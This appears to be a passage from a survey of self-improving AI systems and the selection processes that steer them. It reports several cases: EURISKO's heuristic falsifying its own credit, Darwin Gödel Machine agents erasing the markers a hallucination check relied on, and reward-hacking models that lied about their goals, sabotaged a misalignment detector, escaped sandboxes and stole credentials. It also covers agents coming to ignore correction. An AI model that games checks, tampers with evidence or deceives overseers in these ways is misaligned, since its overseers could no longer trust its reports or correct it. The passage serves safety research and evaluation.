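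A proxy in the outer loop affects the policy through the update rule. Suppose two versions of the update routine differ only in their wording. The first prompts the model for better repairs, and each round adds one genuine repair that passes a test. The second prompts it for more test passes, and each round adds three special cases that each pass a test without fixing the code. After five rounds, the number of passes has risen by 5 with the first version and 15 with the second, so the selection process keeps the second. Every later policy then contains more special cases. If the designers delete them, the routine will soon produce more.

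The loop that updates the agent and the loop that selects the update rule can also reward different things, even when they use the same score. An update rule that responds only to the latest score doesn't reward the agent for preparing for later rounds. But a process that compares update rules by their score in the fifth round favours whatever raised that score, including anything the agent did in the first four rounds to make the fifth easier.

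### A heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, met this problem in a program that invented its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes the program's work on mathematics, circuit design and a war game, among other subjects. The program stored heuristics in the same format as the concepts they worked on, so one heuristic could rewrite another. Each heuristic had a Worth between 0 and 1,000, meant to reflect how useful it had been. Other things being equal, the program preferred heuristics with a higher Worth.

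One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached almost the maximum Worth rating. Lenat did not see why until he monitored it and found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was causal Goodhart, because being on the list normally correlated with usefulness but did not cause it. It was also sensor tampering, because H59 falsified the record that determined its Worth.

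Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to the program's code, so they could have changed any safeguard he added. He finally moved a small amount of code into a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the system could not modify.

An agent can misassign credit even when every record is accurate. In the war game, EURISKO designed fleets of spaceships and tested them in simulated battles. The Worth of energy guns fell because ships could carry enough armour to withstand them. The battles showed that ships with these guns tended to lose, but not why, so EURISKO had to infer the cause. It inferred that a weapon that cannot hit anything at long range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was a good rule, but it did not describe the main problem with energy guns.

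EURISKO did better when it could compare a heuristic's predictions with its results. It once loosened the test for when a heuristic might be relevant by replacing "and" with "or". The new version passed this test much more often but was never truly relevant any more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. Because most of these were likely to be too broad, it gave each only some chance of being followed, tracked how they performed, and eventually kept two. Another new heuristic classed all machine-made heuristics as bad, and it happened to be one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

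Lenat and the Worth scores both influenced which heuristics EURISKO used. During the work on the war game, Lenat reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of running time, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit when the program's fleet won a national tournament. EURISKO's successes are therefore weak evidence that a system can safely choose its own heuristics by their scores.

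### An outer loop that rewards changing the data

H59 raised its Worth by altering a record. An outer loop can also favour learners that change their surroundings so that later scores are easier to earn. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this effect. The shift in the title is a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by driving away users who are hard to predict, instead of by understanding its users better.

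Such shifts can be desirable. A system that warns drivers of collisions should make collisions rarer, even though this makes its predictions wrong. When a shift is undesirable but would improve the learner's performance, designers often rely on the learner not learning to cause it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it with enough training. They asked whether adding an outer loop could reveal an incentive that the inner loop had left hidden.

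The main outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval of ordinary training, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly changes the copies' settings, such as the learning rate. It copies what each learner has learned as well as its settings, so it can select directly for particular behaviour.

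The first test was a prediction problem with two random targets, both averaging zero. The best honest prediction is zero for each, but predicting more than 0.5 for the second target removes all the variation in the first target at the next step. If both targets normally have variance 1, honest predictions have an expected total squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second target adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the first target's error of 1, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner that uses only its current error takes into account the added 0.25 but not the later reduction.

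The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. The researchers set the inner loop to maximise only the current reward, so it should learn to defect. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it shows the agent giving up current reward to improve its future situation.

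Simple learners without an outer loop almost always passed both tests, but large populations often failed under population-based training. This method ranks agents by their reward on the last step of each interval. On that step, a steady cooperator earns 0 and a steady defector loses 1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperator even though the inner loop pushes every agent towards defecting. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual agent for the outer loop to copy, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to act.

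The failure can occur even without an outer loop that optimises over a longer horizon. Population-based training also produced cooperation when each interval lasted a single step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too, so cooperation is correlated with higher rewards in the data. Q-learning can pick up the same correlation without any outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent meant to maximise only the current reward kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

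### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It gives each learner its own copy of the environment, then moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates now improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place. Since population-based training compares learners with one another, helping a rival puts a learner at a disadvantage.

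Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with one-step intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method also assumes that the copies do not affect one another.

It did not work well in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender. Showing users an article on a topic always increased their interest in that topic, and how often each type of user visited depended on how much they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and quicker to learn, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. In many runs, almost all the remaining users were eventually of one type. The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so the result shows only that the outer loop can increase them. Among recommenders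 with the same accuracy, population-based training caused larger shifts when accuracy was above 60% and smaller ones when it was below.

In the coding agent, an update rule might produce quick patches that leave the rest of a program easier or harder to repair. If the selection process judges each rule by its later passes on the same program, it will favour rules that make their own later work easier. Context swapping would have each version continue from code that another version left. This would remove the reward for making one's own later work easier, but it would also remove the reward for writing maintainable code, which designers would then have to reward separately.

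### When the agent can reach too many models

A selection process can also go wrong by giving the agent more possibilities than its data can distinguish. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) analyses this with statistical learning theory and divides self-modification into five axes.

| Axis | What changes | Example in the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How the agent learns from evidence | A new routine for turning scores into edits |
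| Representational | Which models or programs it can express | A library of code templates |
| Architectural | How information flows between its parts | A separate planner or checker |
| Substrate | The computing platform and its memory | A sandbox that keeps less information between tasks |
| Metacognitive | How it chooses and approves edits | A different acceptance gate |

In this theory, a model is a rule that assigns labels to inputs. A set of models is learnable if some number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a model nearly as good as the best in the set, whatever distribution the examples come from. VC dimension, the usual measure of a set's capacity, is the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. For example, the sign of a polynomial of degree d on a line can change at most d times, so polynomials of degree up to d have a VC dimension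 of d + 1 because they can produce every labelling of d + 1 points but not of d + 2.

The theorem is that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee of learnability if and only if the set of all models it could reach by modifying itself has a bounded VC dimension. Both directions follow from classical results, applied to the whole reachable set instead of the models available at one moment. A large enough sample gives a reliable estimate of every model's error if the set's VC dimension is bounded, but no sample size is enough for every possible distribution if it is unbounded.

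Checking each version of the agent separately is not enough. A single fixed program has a VC dimension of zero, because it can label any set of points in only one way. An agent that can turn itself into any program has an infinite VC dimension, even though each of its versions has a VC dimension of zero.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin illustrate the danger with an agent that classifies points between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. The agent can switch to a different training method, which changes how it searches the polynomials already available to it. It can also raise their maximum degree by one whenever this increases its score on the evidence it has.

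Raising the degree of a polynomial can look useful to an agent even when it makes the agent's predictions worse. Suppose the agent fits the polynomial by least squares to 100 labels of +1 or −1, and the labels are coin tosses, so there is nothing to learn. Always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of 1. Each added coefficient reduces the error on these labels by an average of 0.01, but raises the expected error on fresh labels at the same points by 0.01. At degree 49, with 50 coefficients, the error on the original labels has fallen to about 0.5 and the expected error on fresh labels has risen to 1.5. The agent measures only the error on the original labels, so it records an improvement at almost every step.

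With only 100 labels, the fit becomes perfect at degree 99 and the improvement stops. More evidence gives the agent a reason to raise the degree again, and without a cap it can reach unlimited capacity. The paper's proof that this growth continues forever assumes that the agent's utility includes a bonus for capacity itself, which few designers would add on purpose. The theorem about the boundary does not need this assumption. Once capacity is unlimited, the agent cannot restore the guarantee just by improving how it learns.

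An agent that loses the guarantee will not necessarily fail. Large neural networks often perform much better than these worst-case bounds predict, as Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept. Any real computer can run only a finite number of possible programs, so the capacity is always bounded in the strict sense. In practice, its size relative to the amount of data is what matters.

### The Two-Gate rule

The proposed safeguard, the Two-Gate rule, accepts a self-change only if it passes two tests. First, its error on a separate validation set must be lower than the incumbent's by a clear margin:

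new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ).

Second, every model the change makes available must belong to a fixed set with a VC dimension of at most K. The designers choose K based on how much training data they have. ε is the largest likely gap between validation error and true error for any model in the fixed set, and τ is the smallest improvement the designers want to guarantee.

The validation error may understate the candidate's true error by up to ε and overstate the incumbent's by up to ε. Together, these mistakes account for at most 2ε of the apparent improvement, so the true error must have fallen by at least τ. This also limits the number of accepted changes. If the true error starts at 0.5, the best achievable error is 0.1 and τ is 0.01, the agent can make at most 40 changes. The gate can reuse the same validation set because ε covers every model in the fixed set of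 models at once, provided that the designers chose those models and the margins before looking at the validation data.

The price is a large validation set. Up to a constant factor,

ε = √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Take the constant as 1, K = 10 and δ = 0.05. With 10,000 examples, ε is about 0.036, and a candidate needs to improve by 8 percentage points to guarantee a true gain of one point. With only 100 examples, like the coding agent's practice tasks, it would need to improve by 73 points, which is impossible if the incumbent already passes half of them.

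A capacity of 10 is also tiny for a programming agent. Suppose the agent could edit only one 1,000-byte file. The file has about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so the VC dimension could be as high as 8,000. On the same assumptions, reducing ε to 0.1 could take 800,000 validation tasks. A good measure of capacity might show that most of these versions behave alike, but finding such a measure for agents that change several parts at once is an open problem.

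The guarantee also requires i.i.d. data, meaning that all the examples come independently from one fixed distribution. The training and validation sets must be independent of each other too. The recommender in the earlier simulation broke the i.i.d. condition by changing its own users. A coding agent may break it too if people bring it harder faults as it improves. Wang, Dorchen and Jin say that such cases need different statistical tools, though they expect a limit on reachable capacity to remain useful.

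Finally, the agent must not be able to weaken the gate. If it can raise K or lower the margin, it may have a reason to do so whenever the gate blocks a change it would benefit from. The gate must either stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the same limit on capacity. Enforcing the second option requires another protected check, which raises the same problem again, and the paper does not claim to solve this regress. Lenat had stopped it by protecting some code from the agent's changes, which also prevented the agent from improving that code.

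### Losing sensitivity to correction

Designers can't rely on correcting an agent after a bad update rule gets through, because self-changes may also make the agent less responsive to correction (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*). The paper calls an agent teachable if it can still learn general lessons from feedback after any self-changes it is allowed to make. For example, if the coding agent is teachable, telling it that February 1900 had 28 days should also correct its answer for 2100. An agent that only adds a special case for 1900 has followed the correction but hasn't learned the leap-year rule behind it.

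A simple example is an agent that learns from both task reward and human correction, and over time edits its update rule to give less weight to corrections. If each edit reduces that weight by 20%, then after ten edits the same correction has only about 11% of its original effect. Ordinary tests may miss this because the agent keeps improving at its main task.

Selecting versions of an agent by score can produce one that ignores correction, even if no version plans to resist it. If users tell the coding agent to stop writing special cases, versions that obey will pass fewer tests than versions that ignore the request, so a gate that compares only the number of tests passed will keep the ones that ignore it. The change-aware agent in the gridworld, by contrast, avoided its user because it foresaw the effect of being corrected. A model that recognises when it is in training might also influence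 that training by choosing how to behave.

The evidence for a gradual loss of sensitivity is still weak. In a small artificial classification task, Wang, Dorchen and Jin compared a learner that stopped training early with one that trained for more than twice as long, measured by the sum of its step sizes. Both were about 92% accurate on familiar data. After each received the same limited correction, accuracy on new examples of the corrected kind rose by 0.50 percentage points in the first learner and 0.44 in the second. The reported uncertainty on each figure was more than 0.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither learner chose its own update rule, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would make itself less teachable.

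The paper's most practical suggestion is to test teachability directly. The gate would give each candidate a fixed set of corrections, measure how well it applied them to new cases, and reject it if the improvement fell below a set level. Designers could also reserve some of the model's capacity for corrections and prevent ordinary training from using it. However, a candidate that responds well to the test corrections may ignore others, so the test is itself a proxy. Responding readily to feedback also helps only when the feedback is right.

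### How one learned shortcut spreads

A harness edit changes a particular routine, and designers can often see what else depends on that routine. Training a language model's weights is less predictable, because the same weights produce all its behaviour. When training rewards a program that fools its tests, it might strengthen a narrow habit, such as using one trick on one kind of test, or a general tendency to cheat, since either would have produced the program.

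In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to hack their rewards. Researchers gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real programming environments where the tricks worked. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before the tests could run. Another was to create an object that counted as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. A third was to alter the test report to show a pass.

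The model learned to cheat, but its behaviour also changed in ways that nobody had trained. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned. When asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to help people. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment.

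Training on human feedback only partly corrected this. The model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned on programming tasks, which made the problem harder to notice. The researchers then tried inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was allowed. This greatly reduced the misalignment. The model still cheated, but became much less likely to lie or sabotage elsewhere. Strict warnings against cheating led to the most misalignment.

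The proposed explanation is that the instructions change what the model learns from a successful cheat. Rewarding a forbidden cheat reinforces breaking the rules, whereas rewarding an allowed one need not encourage other bad behaviour, because the model is doing as it was told. Anthropic uses inoculation prompting in training its Claude models, as a precaution against reward hacks that it fails to detect. Inoculation prompting does not make the hacked score more accurate, so designers still need better tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers.

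### Attempts to repeat the result

The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models, since outsiders do not have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, on hard programming problems. In one version, the prompt described ways to cheat and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most of the settings tried. In another version, the models first learned about the ways to cheat from about 70,000 artificial documents. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

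The wider misalignment varied between tests and between runs. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved in 65% of trials on a test about framing a colleague, but in only 4% on a test about disrupting a monitor and 2.5% on a set of general questions. In a second run, the same model misbehaved in 39% of trials on the first test. A control model, which had the same training in environments where the tricks did not work, also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating may not explain the whole increase. In two larger models, the artificial documents increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which the Anthropic study had not found.

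Golechha and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. With a higher penalty, a 32-billion-parameter model still cheated, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem, and it showed less misalignment on the other tests. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to its original behaviour, but it may have preserved honest-looking reasoning better than honest problem-solving. A monitor that reads the reasoning would therefore miss more of the cheating.

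In Anthropic's later work, misbehaviour spread differently in a larger model. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model escaped its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to obtain an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader rewarded doing so.

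Unlike the 2025 model, it showed no sign of sabotaging research. Its reasoning was mostly about satisfying the grader or getting a high score, and it appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task. It seems to have generalised from cheating to pursuing reward by almost any means, rather than to a broad wish to do harm.

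Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks in the same simulations. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to recent real incidents, including the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They also found it very hard to detect the model's misalignment with ordinary alignment tests. An acceptance gate that relied on such tests could therefore approve a similar model, and a self-improving system could then use that model to write the next round of updates.

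## What do the records of self-improving systems show?

Developers of several self-improving systems have released the edits, logs and scores from their runs. Researchers can use these to check how often the failures described so far happen and how much of the reported improvement is real.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own harness while its language model stays fixed. A run starts with one simple agent that has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each iteration has three steps.

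1. The system picks a parent from its archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, chooses a feature to add and edits its own code.
2. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
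3. The system archives every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

This selection rule is looser than the acceptance gate in the coding-agent example, because a weak version can still have descendants. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents. The agents are not allowed to change the code that picks parents and maintains the archive.

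Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. In a separate run on the Polyglot benchmark, the best agent passed 38% of the 50 tasks used in the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent passed about 14% of the tasks in each set. A score on 50 tasks has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the drop could be explained by selecting an agent that scored slightly high by chance.

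Most of the improvement seems to have been real. The agent from the SWE-bench run passed 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, twice the starting agent's share, although its search had never used Polyglot. The agent from the Polyglot run gained less on SWE-bench, rising from 20% to 24.5%.

### The missing markers

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside these agents, sometimes produced fake tool calls when its context grew long. It wrote out a command to run the tests, followed by invented output in which every test passed. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a blog post by the system's co-developer Sakana AI, explains that these false logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

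Zhang and colleagues tried to make the system fix this fault itself. In a separate run of 150 iterations, they scored each agent on how well it avoided inventing tool results on three tasks. The harness added markers to its record of every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call instead of making one. An agent could earn one point for avoiding this and a second for using tools every time it called the model. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

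One agent scored 1.67 without gaming the check. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried remedies such as deleting invented tool calls from the model's text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, one of which replaced the markers the check looked for with a different record format. The model could still invent results, but the check passed because it found no markers.

This was sensor tampering, because the check ran correctly but the agent had removed the evidence it relied on. The edit broke an explicit instruction, although a comment in the code describes it as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like routine tidying. A gate that kept the highest-scoring agent would have kept this one instead of the honest one. Sakana AI says it discovered the tampering because the archive records every change.

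Zhang and colleagues found that such hacking was more common when agents could see the checking code. So hiding the code helped, but it was not enough, because an agent can defeat a check it has never seen by editing the evidence that the check relies on.

### An audit of five systems

The earlier example of an accuracy overwritten with 1.0 came from a harness audit by Wang and colleagues, who searched systematically for such edits. They classified each edit by the part of the cycle it affects (execution, evaluation, selection, recording or propagation) and by which of seven obligations it breaks.

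| Obligation | What should be true | How the coding agent might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A score measures what its name implies | Counting attempted repairs as successful ones |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | Saving 100 passes when the total was 58 |
| Procedural integrity | Each step follows the agreed procedure | Rerunning only the failed tasks until they pass |
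| Authorisation and access | Actions stay within permitted limits | Reading the answers to hidden tests |
| Protected files and state | Protected items keep their contents | Rewriting a locked test |
| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version and run | Crediting a candidate with the incumbent's score |
| Completeness | No required item is missing | Leaving failed tasks out of the total |

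Real harness changes don't come with reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues planted the matched pairs of edits described earlier. They had GPT-5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs into each recorded change from the Darwin Gödel Machine and two other systems, HyperAgents and AFlow. The labels came from the instructions given to the model, and people checked a subset. This produced about 1,800 test samples for each of two tasks, judging a given edit and finding harmful edits unaided.

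Claude Opus 5 was best at judging a given edit, with 90.4% accuracy. Finding harmful edits was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of them and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%, but cost about a thirtieth as much, so the researchers used it to audit the released records of five systems.

| System | What it changes | Iterations with at least one finding | Average findings per iteration |
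|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Agents designed by a separate, fixed agent | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | Its task agent and the agent that edits it | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own harness | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | Its research workspace, but not its harness | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | Workflows that combine model calls | 18.3% | 0.18 |

The kinds of finding also varied between systems. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% concerned recording, and in ADAS the largest group concerned execution.

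Many findings also survived selection. The final best agents retained an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, compared with 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. Some had entered in the first ten iterations and remained at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations.

### How far to trust the audit

The auditor's false-positive rate of 6.3% applies to each harmless edit, and one iteration can contain many. In an iteration with 15 harmless edits, the auditor would wrongly flag at least one 62% of the time and produce 0.95 false findings on average. Those figures are close to the 63.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and the 0.94 for HyperAgents, so false alarms could in principle account for much of the result. Systems that make more edits per iteration would also look worse, whatever the quality of the edits.

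As with the detectors of false measurements, many of the auditor's flags will be wrong if violations are rare. About 38% of the flags will be right if one edit in 20 breaks an obligation, and about 75% if one in five does.

Wang and colleagues measured the 6.3% false-alarm rate on planted edits that closely resembled harmful ones. Ordinary edits should be easier to clear, so the rate on real changes could be lower. The auditor also missed a quarter of the planted violations, so it probably missed some real ones. The percentages give only a rough idea of how common violations are. To get better estimates, people would need to check a random sample of the findings from each system.

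An edit can be correctly flagged in the audit without being cheating, because the classification does not depend on intent or on whether the edit raised the score. This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the main run's agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine also improved on benchmarks that the search never used, which suggests that tampering was not the main source of its gains.

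The retained findings also don't show that selection favours tampering. At the average rate for HyperAgents, a line of six edited versions would accumulate 5.6 findings if nobody removed them, slightly more than the 5.2 in the final agents. To test whether selection favours tampering, researchers would need to compare the rate of findings among ancestors of the best agents with the rate in other branches.

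Firmer evidence shows that later versions can inherit a known fault. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave HyperAgents a contaminated benchmark. Some of its tasks used self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects. The system added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Selection doesn't favour removing such an instruction if the benchmark doesn't penalise insecure code.

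### A lineage in which reward hacking fell

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trend in the opposite direction. It describes AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent has a fixed budget to improve a piece of code, guided by a public score. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's harness. The system keeps a rewrite only if the research agent then produces final solutions that do better on private data it never saw.

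In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. To test whether the resulting agents had learned to exploit scores, Srikanth and colleagues gave them a kind of task the loop had not used, speeding up kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors). The agents could see how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers later placed the kernels in programs that train neural networks, and counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in the training program or kept less than half of its speed-up there.

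| Agent | Rate of reward hacking in 38 cases |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Best agent after 47 rewrites | 39% |
| Final agent, from rewrite 85 | 32% |
| Human-designed agent | 39% |

These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. If the cases were independent, chance would produce a difference as large as the one between 21 and 12 about one time in 20. The three-case difference between the final agent and the human-designed one could easily be due to chance. All the self-improved agents came from a single run, so other runs might not show the same trend.

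The definition is also broad enough to include a kernel that is legitimately fast in isolation but fits badly into a larger program, as with the SpecBench features that worked alone but not together. And because an agent can only count as hacking if it achieves a speed-up in isolation, a lower hacking rate could partly reflect fewer of those speed-ups.

### Why the two studies differ

The results of the audit and the kernel test are compatible, because the audit checked code changes for broken obligations, while the kernel test measured what finished agents did on new tasks. A system could keep several faulty logging edits and still produce agents that exploit scores less often. The audit did not cover AIDE², so a direct comparison would require running both tests on the same system.

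The selection method may explain some of the difference. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents read logs from the same benchmark that determines their scores. AIDE² separates the feedback from the scoring, so a research agent that exploits the public score gains nothing unless its solution also does well on private data. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² scored and rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score. A gate that used the public score might have accepted them. The separation isn't complete, though, because the agent that writes the rewrites sees the private grades of earlier versions.

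A more direct explanation is that the final agent's harness adds a reminder to every request for code, saying that private data will determine the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions. Clearer instructions greatly reduced cheating in the chess and contradictory-test experiments, so this reminder could account for much of the lower rate. Srikanth and colleagues did not identify which rewrites lowered it. Repeating the kernel tasks without the reminder would test this explanation.

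The final agent has another apparent safeguard, meant to avoid choosing a solution that was merely lucky. It penalises each leading solution according to how far its score lies from the median of the leading group. When the researchers replayed this rule on the recorded runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. A reviewer who counted safeguards in the code would still have given the agent credit for it.

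The final agent also added a patch to repair one task's private scoring script, which failed every test case if any single case crashed. The researchers present the patch as good behaviour, which seems fair. But it also means that the agent's code could affect its own private grade, so a less helpful edit might have done so too.

### Gains that came from faulty scorers

In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) classified every recorded attempt in 14 research projects. His system's agents search for better solutions to problems in areas such as quantum information, circuit routing and astronomy. They can edit their solutions but not the scoring code. Of the 104 attempts, 39 beat their starting solution on the public score, but eight of those owed some or all of their gain to flaws in a scorer that Ganesan later fixed.

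This one-in-five figure covers solutions, not changes the system made to itself, and includes only the scoring faults he discovered. In one project, agents had to design the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. After one agent found a genuine design with five parameters, another reduced the count to one by rewriting four of them as constants in the program. In the astronomy project, agents submitted instrument glitches as possible planets because the scorer gave credit for them.

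Agents described the exploit in two of the four incidents, once in a notebook and once when asked about risks. Ganesan concludes that reading the notebooks is a way to detect gaming that takes little effort. It works only while agents report what they are doing, and the agent that used a chess engine did not report doing so.

In a later test, the system chose its own problem and wrote its own scorer. The task was to find a fixed sequence of comparisons, called a sorting network, that sorts any list of 31 numbers in fewer than the record 180 comparisons. The agent that wrote the scorer reversed the scale by mistake. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. An automatic validation step, a hostile audit by another agent and an independent check of the result all missed the error. They tested whether the scorer accepted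 valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it gave better networks higher scores.

The Infinity Machine can also edit its own prompts, tools and notes, but Ganesan reports only one such edit that reached the gate. That edit added four lessons from earlier runs and raised the score on practice tasks from 0.927 to 0.944, but did not change the score on held-out tasks. The gate rejected it because it doubled the cost. All the project's results therefore came from the original harness or from changes that Ganesan made by hand, and he accepts that he has no evidence of self-improvement yet.

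### How well studies support their claims

Chen and colleagues reviewed 114 studies, posted up to October 2026, that tested an improvement loop. In 90 of these, the researchers described their system as recursively self-improving. The review recorded what kinds of test those 90 studies reported.

| Test | Share of the 90 studies |
|---|---|
| Any evaluation beyond the tasks used during development | 90% |
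| Evaluation on tasks never used for selection | 60% |
| Comparison with another method on the same budget | 37% |
| At least two evaluated runs of the whole loop | 22% |
| A control such as random feedback | 19% |

Controls matter because a loop can appear to improve when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues consider a gate that accepts any candidate with a higher score than the incumbent's. If every candidate is really as good as the first version, and scores differ only by independent luck, the first candidate has a one-in-two chance of beating the starting score. The second has a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of acceptances from N candidates is therefore

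1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

If 99 rewrites are no better than the original and their scores differ only by noise, about 4.2 of them will still set a new best score on average, and the highest score will exceed the starting score by an average of 2.5 standard deviations. AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites in its main run, and two and four in two further runs, so the number of acceptances is weak evidence that it improved. The results on benchmarks not used for selection are much stronger evidence. On one set of programming contests, for example, the average score rose from 1,536 to 1,790, with standard errors of 33 and 9.

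The same calculation supports the Darwin Gödel Machine's main result. Even if each agent had been scored on only 60 tasks, picking the highest scorer of 80 candidates would have added about 13 points by luck on average, far less than the 30-point gain on SWE-bench.

In 24 of the 114 studies, researchers reported gains during development that carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate evaluation. In one robotics study, the loop repeatedly accepted changes that passed its checks, but the robot never completed its task in 123 rounds. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary of the region that counted as reaching the object. We can't calculate a failure rate from these 24 cases, because most studies did not report results in a form that would show whether gains carried over.

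An AI assistant did the first round of classification for the review and made many mistakes. In a random sample that people checked, only 45% of the self-described self-improving systems had results on tasks never used for selection, and only 14% had at least two evaluated runs. The shares in the table may therefore be too high. The review also covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a similar one. It shows what researchers tested, so a missing control does not mean a system failed to improve.

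The evidence is weakest for the claim that a system has become better at improving itself. Of 26 studies that made this claim, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four tested earlier and later versions of the improver on the same starting system with the same budget. Without a common starting point, a later version may look better only because its starting system is easier to improve.

Zhang and colleagues compared a full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine with one in which the original agent made all the edits. The full run did better, which shows that letting the improver change helped over the whole run. But the two runs soon had different agents to edit, so the comparison can't show that a later improver would do better than the original if both edited the same agent.

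Srikanth and colleagues tested one of their self-improved agents against the human-designed agent from a common starting point, putting each in charge of the outer loop for three runs. The final private grades averaged 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. Results varied too much between runs to show whether either was the better improver.

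## Can an acceptance test guarantee that each self-change is an improvement?

The self-improving systems described so far keep changes based on their scores, some of which can result from luck or a faulty scorer. A stricter acceptance gate might do better. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

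### Proof before change

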